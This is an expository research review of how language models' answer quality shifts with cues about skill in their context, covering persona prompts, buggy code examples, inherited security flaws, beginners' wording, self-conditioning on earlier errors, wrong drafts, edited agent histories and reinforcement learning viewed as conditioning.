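An experiment could present the same level of skill in three ways. The prompt could command it ("You are a layperson"), state it as a fact about a document ("A layperson wrote the answers below"), or show it through earlier answers of the right quality. If only the command lowers accuracy, the model is obeying it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) uses a version of the third method. It gives agents personas that range upwards from a high school student and forbids them to state their credentials, so a conversation partner can learn their expertise only from how they behave.

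The test would also run each version with an added sentence such as "Whatever the role, give the most accurate answer you can." This removes any request for mistakes but keeps the information about the author. If the drop in accuracy disappears, it was probably due to obedience, whereas inference is the more likely cause if it remains. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried a related instruction, telling models that a persona's irrelevant details should not affect their answers. It helped only the models with 70 billion parameters or more, so the test would need large models.

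To test expert personas, the experimenter would first sort the questions by how often the model answers them correctly without a persona. If the persona helped on questions the model sometimes gets right but not on those it never does, that would suggest that the model's knowledge limits the gains. If the persona didn't help even on the first group, the experimenter could replace "an expert" with a stronger credential, such as "three specialists checked this answer and found it correct". An improvement would then mean that the ordinary claim was weak evidence, while no improvement would suggest that the model was already performing at its best.

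The experiment also needs a measure of how much rewording alone changes accuracy. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) uses 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as control personas for this purpose. The paraphrases all mean roughly the same thing, so an expert persona's effect on accuracy can be attributed to its meaning only if it is larger than the differences among them.

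## Prompts that contain the user's mistakes

The effect of a persona prompt is hard to interpret because the model may only be following instructions. A user who leaves a bug in some code is not asking for more bugs, so instruction-following is a less likely explanation if the output gets worse. The third claim, that visible errors lower the quality of what follows, is therefore easier to test than the claim about stated competence.

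### Buggy examples in the Codex paper

An early test comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. (A different Chen led the work on *Decision Transformer*.) They trained Codex, a GPT model, on 159 GB of public Python code from GitHub. The 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests, when given one attempt per problem.

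For 30 of these problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step too early. They then asked Codex to solve 158 HumanEval problems using three versions of the prompt. One version included three of the 30 problems with correct solutions, another included the same three with buggy solutions, and the third had no examples. No problem appeared among its own examples, and its solution did not use their code.

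Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The paper shows the pass rates only in a graph. Chen and colleagues added a comment to some prompts with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". This helped a little, but most of the gap remained. Codex had not been trained as an assistant, so the comment may have worked less as an instruction than as another line in the file that mentions earlier bugs.

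Chen and colleagues call this misalignment rather than incompetence for two reasons. The model wrote better code after correct examples, so it had the ability. They also assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise a request for correct code, so it could in principle tell when a user wanted that. They did not do the fine-tuning, so the second reason is weaker.

If the model infers skill from the examples in its prompt, its accuracy with no examples should fall between its accuracy with wrong examples and with correct ones. In the invented example of experts and novices, with 30% experts, accuracy would be 62% with no examples, about 50% (the novices' level) after three wrong answers, and about 79% after three correct ones. Codex did do worse with no examples than with correct ones, but this could also be because correct examples show a model what a finished answer looks like.

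Chen and colleagues thought the unfamiliarity of the buggy examples was unlikely to be a large factor in Codex's poor results, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they had chosen bugs that are common there. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) gives some support for this view. It found quality issues in 4.98% of 4.4 million public Python functions, and a model fine-tuned on those functions produced such issues at a similar rate, 5.85%.

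But three flawed functions in a row could still be unusual. If flaws were scattered at random at that rate, this would happen about once in 8,000 times. Flaws are presumably more concentrated, because a careless programmer writes more than one function. A model would learn to infer carelessness from a bug because of that same concentration, so the reply to the objection and the theory of inferred quality both depend on it.

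Chen and colleagues proposed several remedies, including removing buggy code from the training data and labelling code by quality, then requesting the high label. AlphaCode used correctness labels in this way a year later. *Quality In, Quality Out* tried removal, and the model trained on the filtered data wrote significantly fewer flawed functions and was no worse at solving the task.

### Four explanations for the same drop

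A fall in quality after a mistake has at least four possible causes, and each predicts a different result in a controlled test.

| Explanation | What should make the output worse | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred low quality | Any sign of an unskilled author | An error of a kind that can't occur in the new task |
| Copying | An error the model can repeat | Checking whether the new errors are of the same kind as the old |
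| Loss of information | An error that hides or distorts something the task needs | Keeping the error but supplying the correct information elsewhere |
| Unfamiliar input | Any unusual text, even if it is correct | Correct text that the model finds equally improbable |

The unrelated error is the most useful control because copying and loss of information both predict that it will do no harm. If it does harm, the remaining rival explanation is that the input is unfamiliar, as with the chess model's random openings. The last control in the table addresses that explanation.

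Loss of information is unlikely in the Codex experiment, because the description of the new problem was complete. Pass rates can't distinguish the other three explanations, since a failed test doesn't show what kind of bug caused it.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks on which larger models do worse, and classes the Codex result as "unwanted imitation". In the training data, buggy code is more likely than clean code to be followed by further bugs, so a model that predicts the data better will reproduce more of them. This explanation applies whether the model infers low quality from the prompt or copies the prompt's bugs.

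They also point out that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code in absolute terms even after buggy examples, although the gap widened. The wider gap may need no special explanation. If every model lost a fifth of its correct answers, one that solved 10% of the problems would lose 2 percentage points and one that solved 30% would lose 6.

Another of their tasks shows that larger models can do worse after examples that contain no mistakes. The prompt gives ten worked examples of judging whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. All ten answers are correct, but every good bet also wins and every bad one loses. In the final question, a bad bet wins. Small models scored around chance, while many larger ones scored below it, apparently because they had learned from the examples that a winning bet was a good decision.

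Nothing in those examples suggests an incompetent author, so copying a pattern is enough to cause harm that grows with model size. GPT-4 did well on the same task. Chen and colleagues expected the problem with buggy prompts to persist or get worse in bigger models, but McKenzie and colleagues give several reasons to distrust such extrapolations, including trends that reversed at larger scales.

### Bugs in unfinished code

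The mistake can also be in the program that the model has to finish. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct HumanEval solutions and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They then cut the program off after the change and had the model write the rest. The table gives the percentage of finished programs that passed all the tests. In the last column, the model received only the problem description and the function's header.

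| Model | Correct beginning | Buggy beginning | No beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

Real mistakes had a similar effect. Dinh and colleagues used pairs of rejected and accepted contest entries by the same programmer, and found that success rates fell from 24–38% to 1–4%.

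These very large drops are poor evidence that the models inferred a bad programmer. The altered operator stayed in the program that the tests ran, so even a perfect continuation of the original would fail. In 90% of the best model's failures that the researchers inspected, the model had not reacted to the bug and wrote the same common completions as before. Dinh and colleagues complain that the models were too insensitive to the mistake, whereas if the third claim were right, the models would respond to it by writing worse code.

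The models occasionally adapted to the change. In one program, where it had turned "not equal" into "equal", the model reorganised the remaining steps so that the result was still correct. Automatic repair helped more often, raising the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model's score from 3.1% to about 24%. But repairing finished programs that had begun with correct code lowered its score from 54.9% to 27.7%, because the repair program also changed correct code.

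Models can reproduce known bugs even when the prompt does not contain them. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 bugs from real Java projects, gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and asked them to continue. GPT-4o reproduced the bug exactly in 152 cases and the correction exactly in 151. Of its completions that were closer to the bug than to the correction, 83% matched the bug character for character. Across all seven models, this share was about 40% according to the paper's table, but 44% according to its abstract.

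The model never saw the faulty line, so it could not have copied it from the prompt. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the faulty versions along with the corrected ones, which fits the near-equal split for GPT-4o. They report similar patterns on newer bugs that were less likely to be in the training data, so people and models may both tend to make mistakes on some of these lines. In either case, when a model writes a bug after a passage of human code, the passage did not necessarily cause it.

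### Insecure code elsewhere in the project

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a close counterpart to the Codex experiment, this time on security and with 2026 models. It tested coding agents, which explore a project's files, write new code and run it. Both of the paper's experiments used GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and one also used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

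The first experiment had 96 tasks, each to write a new web application within a project. Each task had three versions, in which the project already contained finished applications that were secure, finished applications with known kinds of security hole, or no other applications. The new application did not need the existing ones. The researchers ran real attacks on the new application, for example by trying to read its database through a search box. Compared with having no other applications in the project, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it.

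The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in five widely used C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code at a place with a known memory flaw and asked the agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project either included the necessary safety check or lacked it. The agents wrote secure code less often when the check was missing, by 35.4 points on average and 49.0 at most.

Sun and colleagues also ran the control with an unrelated error, giving the agents neighbours with security holes of a kind that could not occur in the new application. The security of the new code changed only a little. A model that had inferred that the programmer was careless should have written less secure code there too, so this result supports copying as the explanation. The evidence is limited, though, because even the holes that did apply had a small average effect in that experiment. An unrelated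 flaw in the C and C++ projects, where the effect was ten times as large, would be a much better test.

The difference between the two experiments also suggests copying. In the second, the nearby code did nearly the same job as the missing piece and could serve as a template. When the researchers asked the agents to explain a vulnerable choice, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project. These explanations may not describe what caused the choice, but they are consistent with the other results.

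The agents may copy existing flaws partly to match the project's conventions, as programmers joining a project are usually expected to do. Telling the agents to follow the existing style increased the effect. Warning them about existing code, or asking for secure code in general, reduced it but did not remove it. When asked to review their own code, the agents identified the security hole in 69.9% of cases, so they often had the knowledge to avoid it. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about Codex.

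A slightly older study found no significant copying of vulnerabilities. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI-written code, includes an experiment in which six models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote code based on 200 short functions. Each function came in a vulnerable version and a corrected one. The vulnerable version increased the number of vulnerabilities by 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant for any model. Telling the models to imitate the pattern made no difference.

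The null result may be less firm than it looks. Across the six models, 287 vulnerabilities appeared only after the vulnerable version and about 187 only after the corrected one. That is a ratio of about three to two in favour of copying, though *SoK* describes it as symmetrical, and the paper's test does not use the fact that both groups had the same functions. Even so, the effect was much smaller than in the C and C++ projects. The models in the *SoK* experiment saw a single function, whereas Sun and colleagues' agents worked in a real project whose other code they had reason to imitate.

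### Beginners' wording and spelling

Clumsy vocabulary, spelling mistakes and an informal tone can also reveal that a prompt's writer is inexperienced, even if the prompt contains no bugs. Many people worry that these signs lead to worse answers.

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw a few examples of what a function should do and had to describe it in words so that a model could write it. A prompt could fail because it sounded like a beginner's or because it left out something the model needed, and the researchers tested these two possibilities separately.

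To test wording, they swapped technical terms for others that students commonly use, one concept at a time, and ran the prompts on GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. Replacing a beginner's term with the standard one never reliably improved the results. Some replacements of standard terms with beginners' terms made the results worse. In all three models, these included calling a list a "set" and telling the function to "print" a result when it should return it. Both words mean something else in programming, so these changes made the prompt wrong as well as unprofessional. Calling a string of text a "word" or a "phrase" sounds just as amateurish, but it reliably hurt only the smallest model.

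To test the effect of content, experienced teachers listed the pieces of information each problem required and checked which ones each prompt contained. With the older OpenAI model the students had used, 90% of the final prompts that included everything succeeded, compared with 29% of those that were missing anything. The figures were 86% and 46% for GPT-4o, and 57% and 16% for the larger Llama model.

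One student's attempts show the difference. The task was to add up a shopping bill with tax. The first description was in lower case with hardly any punctuation, and it failed because it did not mention rounding. The second kept the same wording, added an equally informal request for two decimal places, and passed. Students who were stuck mostly reworded what they had already written without adding the missing information.

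Missing information therefore explains most of the beginners' failures. Comparing complete and incomplete prompts shows only a correlation, though, since students who forget a requirement may also write worse in other ways. The experiment on wording does show causation, but it changed one term at a time and left the rest of the prompt sounding like a beginner's. If a model infers skill from the whole text, correcting one word would hardly change its estimate. Lucchetti and colleagues have shown that vocabulary matters little by itself, but many small signs of inexperience could still have a combined effect.

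Results on code examples suggest the same conclusion. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) found that removing descriptive variable names from the worked examples in a prompt lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points, while changing the formatting mattered far less. Messy formatting and meaningless names both suggest a careless programmer, but only meaningless names also remove information about what the code does.

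The evidence on spelling is less direct. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' tasks, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including any typo, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the typo, but larger ones corrected it more often. A single misspelling evidently did not lead the larger models to continue in a careless style. However, the other sentences in the prompt had no errors, so there was little reason to infer a careless writer. The task also did not measure whether typos make an answer less accurate. The earlier tests of politeness found no consistent effect of tone.

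A direct test could start with student prompts that contain all the necessary information. One version would rewrite them in a professional style, and another would add spelling mistakes only to words that do not matter to the task. Neither change would remove information the model needs or give it a bug to copy. If the typos lowered accuracy, a third version with rare but correctly spelt words in the same places would show whether unfamiliarity alone was responsible. Based on the vocabulary experiment, a professional style alone would probably make little difference.

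## Histories that contain the model's own mistakes

A chat assistant or coding agent reads its own earlier output each time it continues a conversation. If mistakes in the prompt lower the quality of what follows, one mistake could make the next more likely, and a long task could get steadily worse even if the user makes none. *Self-conditioning* is a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones.

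### A running total with planted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested for self-conditioning with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user names one word, and the model looks up that word's number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total.

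Models got this wrong surprisingly soon. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

One wrong total normally makes the later totals wrong too, so Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the total should be 50 but the model said 57, and the next word is worth 10, then 67 is correct. Carried-over errors can't lower this score, but it still fell as the runs went on.

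Accuracy could have fallen because the history was long or because it contained mistakes. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone lowered it somewhat. It fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, so mistakes also contributed.

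Larger models coped better with length but not with mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, all without thinking, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their accuracy still fell consistently as the planted error rate rose. (The paper gives these results only as graphs.)

A model that corrected an earlier mistake by returning to the true total would be marked wrong. This probably didn't matter here, because without written working even the largest of these models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in one reply, let alone re-add a hundred.

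The experiment shows that a history of mistakes causes more mistakes, but it doesn't show why. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect both to learning from examples in a prompt and to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. In the first case, the model copies the history, learning from it that totals need not add up. In the second, the model infers from the mistakes that the work is low quality and continues at that level. The planted and the new errors were both wrong totals, so either explanation fits.

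The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. However, they were looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, so these figures mostly measure repetition.

### Why thinking might help

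A *thinking* model writes out long reasoning before it answers, usually because it was trained to do so with reinforcement learning. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 regardless of the planted error rate, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the protection may come from the chat format, which removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. They note that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The model still needs the last total to do the sum, so it presumably took that total as given and ignored the earlier ones.

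Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still got worse when the history contained more errors. When their earlier reasoning was left out of the history, these models stopped writing any reasoning, despite the instruction. They were copying the form of their earlier replies, which is unrelated to skill.

Deleting all but the most recent turns improved Gemma 3 12B's performance, which gives the second explanation some support. But the deletion also shortened the history, and it works only for tasks where the last total is all that matters. Asking models to check their previous total helped much less. The checks filled Gemma's context window, and the Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

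### Actions as evidence about who is acting

In theory, a model is likely to make errors when it reads its own output as if someone else had written it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The training data record an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that learns from these records, but can't see what the expert knew, will choose each box half the time. But because the opened box always contains the prize in the records, once the model has chosen box 1 it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the real chance is still one half.

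Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* what the model observes afterwards. Ordinary conditioning gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the evidence that the action provides about the hidden fact. It is legitimate when the expert acted, because the expert's choice depended on θ. The model's own choice did not, so Ortega and colleagues drop that factor for actions the model chose itself, which they write as do(a):

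P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The model can then learn from the results of its action but not from having taken it. They point out that requesting a return involves the same error. The user chooses the request, but conditioning treats it as evidence that the return occurred. This is why a model asked for the highest return buys the lottery ticket.

The hidden fact in their examples concerns the task, but it could also be the skill of whoever is acting. In the invented mixture with 95% experts, one visible error lowered accuracy from 88% to 82%. A model that treats its own answers as evidence of skill would lose as much accuracy after its own mistake, and would drop to 67% after two wrong answers in a row and 55% after three. If it ignored that evidence, it would stay at 88%.

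This does not predict a general decline. If a model samples all its answers exactly from the mixture, about 95% of its runs will settle into expert behaviour and 5% into novice behaviour, and average accuracy will stay at 88% on every turn. Inferred skill could therefore explain the harm from planted errors in the running-total task, but the decline in the models' natural runs needs a further explanation, such as the growing length of the history or errors that occur more often than the models' predictions imply.

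The theory is consistent with the suggestion that reinforcement learning helps. Ortega and colleagues note that reinforcement learning normally treats actions as choices rather than as evidence about a hidden fact. They also show that the problem disappears when the model can observe everything the expert knew.

### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Later work found that mistakes in the context also affect thinking models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions. They told the model to check each solution step by step, say whether it was correct, and then write a full solution of its own. The eight tasks included competition mathematics, science questions, code and Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They kept only problems that strong open models sometimes solved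 and sometimes got wrong. The wrong solutions came from those same open models, so they were not always the tested model's own work.

A wrong draft usually lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points in mathematics and often by more on other tasks. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Game of 24 fell from 78% to 43% after one wrong draft and to 25% after two. The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On a set of 21 competition problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%.

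Some of these losses must come from models that judged the draft correct and adopted it, as the prompt allowed. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a version that told the model the draft was wrong. They also filtered the original attempts, keeping only those in which the model had itself called the draft wrong. The table gives accuracy on 132 of the harder GPQA Diamond questions. The last column compares accuracy in the attempts they kept with accuracy on the same questions without a draft.

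| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Change when the model called the draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.2% | 35.7% | 44.1% | −9.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0% | 16.9% | 32.1% | −19.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 64.9% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | 51.6% | 35.3% | 50.3% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 54.9% | −12.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 27.1% | 38.2% | −12.2 |

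Four of the six models here were still harmed by the mistake when they recognised it, but the result also depends on the task. On Game of 24, when the models had judged the draft wrong, five of the six came within 4 points of their accuracy without a draft or exceeded it. Both comparisons may understate the remaining harm, because attempts in which a model judges the draft correctly are likely to be better in general. In a multiple-choice test, knowing that the draft is wrong also rules out an option.

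The label helps distinguish between the explanations because it makes the draft's author look less competent. If inferred low skill caused the harm, the label should have increased it, but on GPQA the label improved accuracy in all six models. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B on competition mathematics, where the labelled draft did more harm than the unlabelled one on all four sets of problems, in one case lowering accuracy from 44% to 25%. That result comes from only 60 problems and has no obvious explanation.

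The researchers also used Game of 24 to measure copying. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and compared two solutions by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it. This held even when the prompt no longer allowed the model to reuse the draft's ideas, and generally held when the model had called the draft wrong. Low skill would explain why the new solutions were worse, but not why they resembled that particular draft.

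The same tendency can undo the benefit of asking a model to improve its own work. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote among independent attempts kept improving. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. On ten competition problems, accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

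### Repeating the same wrong answer

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler history. The user asks a question, the assistant gives a wrong answer, and this exchange repeats up to ten times before the user asks the same question again. The user never says the answer was wrong. On 43 questions about shapes and space, accuracy fell by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three small open models, more repetitions nearly always did more harm.

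The researchers also checked which wrong answers seven small models gave on GPQA Diamond. They had planted one of the three wrong options at random, so a third of the models' mistakes would match it by chance. After two wrong turns, 45% to 87% of mistakes matched it, depending on the model. After ten, more than 75% matched in every model.

The figures for one of these models, Qwen3-4B, give a rough estimate of how often it made other mistakes. After three wrong turns, it answered 17% of the questions correctly. Between 87% and 90% of its mistakes probably repeated the planted answer, since those are the rates after two and five wrong turns, so the other two wrong options together received only about 8% to 11% of all its answers. With no planted answer, those two options would receive two-thirds of its mistakes on average, and it would need an accuracy of at least 83% to choose them so rarely.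 Its accuracy without a planted answer is almost certainly far lower, since the larger Qwen3-8B scored 61% with thinking on in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

Qwen3-4B thus chose the planted option in place of the other wrong options as well as the right one. If it had inferred that it was continuing the work of a poor student, it should have chosen all the wrong options more often. Its answers should also have varied more between attempts, but they varied much less. Over 50 attempts per question, the entropy of its answers fell from 0.78 bits to 0.02 bits after ten wrong turns. Choosing among four options at random would give 2 bits.

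Models also repeat themselves when the earlier answer is correct. Nam and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a correct program as its own reply in each of the previous five turns. On three of five coding problems, it then wrote the identical program in all 50 attempts. Without that history, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those problems. A correct program doesn't suggest incompetence, so this loss of variety must have another cause.

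### When thinking protects and when it doesn't

Thinking protected Qwen3 in the running-total task, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B lost a lot of accuracy after wrong drafts even with thinking on. The models belong to the same family, so the difference most likely comes from the tasks.

A model that only needs to add one number to the latest total has little use for older totals. A wrong draft gives the model a complete solution to follow, and Cheng and colleagues' prompt made the model read it closely. Their problems were also hard enough that models often failed without a draft, whereas a single addition is easy for a model that can write out its working, so it makes few mistakes whatever its history contains.

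The results with wrong drafts also limit how far Sinha and colleagues' second explanation applies. Cheng and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning from their drafts too, but the drafts still did harm, so removing old reasoning is not enough to prevent this if the visible answer contains a worked solution. In Nam and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limited thinking budget also did worse after repeated wrong answers to the same question.

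Reinforcement learning seems to help a model recover from earlier mistakes mainly if the training includes histories with mistakes. Nam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions about people's beliefs and intentions, then tested it after three turns of wrong answers. It scored 41% before training, 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 71% after reinforcement learning with mistakes planted in the prompts. Part of the gain could come from learning to avoid whatever answer the history shows, and the gain did not reliably carry over to live conversations in which the model had to correct its own errors. The small effect of ordinary training is not surprising, because training on single questions gives a model no practice at recovering from a bad history.

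Most of the harm from wrong answers to the same question therefore seems to come from repetition, along with some misplaced trust in the draft. Inferred low quality is most plausible for the non-thinking models in the running-total task, because the right total changes every turn and an old one is rarely the answer. But these models may only have copied the pattern of giving totals that don't add up. The control with an unrelated error could test this, for example by mixing in questions about capital cities and planting wrong answers only to those.

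### Cleaning the record

If models repeat the mistakes they see, one remedy is to remove those mistakes from the history. Software that manages agents already shortens and repairs long histories. But editing the history does not undo any changes an agent's mistake made to a file or database.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied 319 points at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as a meal in a weekly schedule. They restored each situation exactly, edited the history but left the wrong value in the plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the model got right.

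| History given to the model | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no information | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the mistake and giving the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The models scored 6.4 points lower with the rewritten history, which hid the mistake, than with the original. If seeing the mistake had made the models careless, hiding it should have helped. Part of the drop probably came from the models not correcting an entry that the history listed as done, but 4.1 points were lost on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that loss. This is only limited evidence against the idea that the models infer low quality from the history, because the original history reported the wrong entry as a success and the models may not have recognised it as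 a mistake.

The rewritten history is also evidence against the simplest copying explanation, because it contained the right value and the models did worse. The note that helped differed from it in several ways, such as coming from the user and saying that work remained. In a separate collection, a note that identified the mistake without giving the right value had no clear effect, while giving the right value alone provided most of the benefit.

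Their other experiment used 65 tasks on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the history reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. The table shows how often the same two models completed the whole task.

| State of the database | History reports success | History reports failure |
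|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

A true report of failure helped, but a false one did harm and sometimes led to duplicated work. In tasks where the step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Wording may account for some of the effect, because only the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed. In six of eight models, the benefit of a success report clearly depended on the state of the database.

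The two accurate histories led to similar results, 45.4% after a real failure and 48.8% after a real success, even though the models given the real failure still had to repeat the step. So one visible failure had little effect when the history described it correctly. But these failures were single technical faults, and a long run of the model's own errors might have a larger effect.

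## What reinforcement learning leaves for a prompt to select

Reinforcement learning may already have made good answers the default, which is what an expert prompt is supposed to do. Comparing models before and after this training shows how much a prompt can still improve or worsen their answers.

### Conditioning stored in the weights

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write π₀(x) for the probability the base model gives to a text *x*, r(x) for the text's reward, π for the model in training and β for the strength of the penalty. The training maximises

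average r(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average is over texts that π writes, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible result is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Korbak later led the work on good and bad tokens in pretraining.) The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, rewrites the training objective as β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is a constant, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

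This is another version of the reweighting formula. It multiplies each text's base probability by a factor that grows with the text's reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). As β approaches zero, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero and the right answers keep their relative probabilities, which is the same as conditioning the base model on being right. Sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer would give the same distribution. Training stores this distribution in the weights, so the user no longer has to ask for right answers.

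In the invented example with 30% experts, the base model's accuracy was 62%, or 68.5% after a claim of expertise and 53.2% after a visible error. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 7.4 in each case, which raises the three figures to 92.3%, 94.1% and 89.3%. After training, the claim raises accuracy by 1.8 points instead of 6.5, and the error lowers it by 3.0 points instead of 8.8.

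This assumes that training improves the model equally after every prompt. If the improvement depends on the kind of prompt used in training, a different prompt could reduce performance much more. Real training also departs from the formula. Several of the experiments below used no penalty, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance.

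### Two tokens that elicit reasoning

A base model can sometimes match its trained version with no change to its weights. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, did this by supplying the first one or two tokens of the answer and letting the model write the rest. (This is a different group from the one behind the robot method ALIGN.)

The search for a good opening started with the 20 openings that the model was most likely to produce. The model completed 16 answers from each, on 30 mathematics problems. The search selected the opening whose answers agreed with one another most, so it never used the correct answers.

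For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the opening found by the search was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Adding it raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42.2% to 77.9%. A version trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored 75.0%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72.2% to 86.6%, about the same as the version trained by reinforcement learning.

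The opening "Okay" did better than an opening that contained a claim about quality. Wang and colleagues also ran an optimiser that used the correct answers and a second language model to propose openings. It selected "Let's analyze the problem carefully" for Olmo, which scored 67.0%, and a 64-token opening promising methodical work for Qwen, which scored 79.3%. They ran the optimiser only once per model, so it may have missed better wording.

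"Okay" works because of the training data. The word opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's *mid-training* data, which the model sees late in pretraining. These traces are machine-written solutions that work through a problem at length. To test whether the association was causal, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the mid-training from the same starting point.

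With the original data, answers that began with "Chicken" were right 2.4% of the time. With the edited data, they were right 37.2% of the time, close to the 38.3% for "Okay" in the same model. "Okay" still worked when the researchers supplied it, probably because the model had learned the association before mid-training, but the model almost never produced it unprompted.

A similar edit, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, raised the score with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt from 6% to 17%. After the edit, "Think step by step" scored 15%.

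These openings work like an unintended quality label, though "Okay" seems to select a way of working more than it selects a skilled author. Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of answers that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". Extra length alone doesn't explain the gain, because some other openings produced even longer answers but scored below the model with no cue.

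The effect also depends on the model. None of the openings tested usefully improved Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest results come from models trained on many reasoning traces with similar openings.

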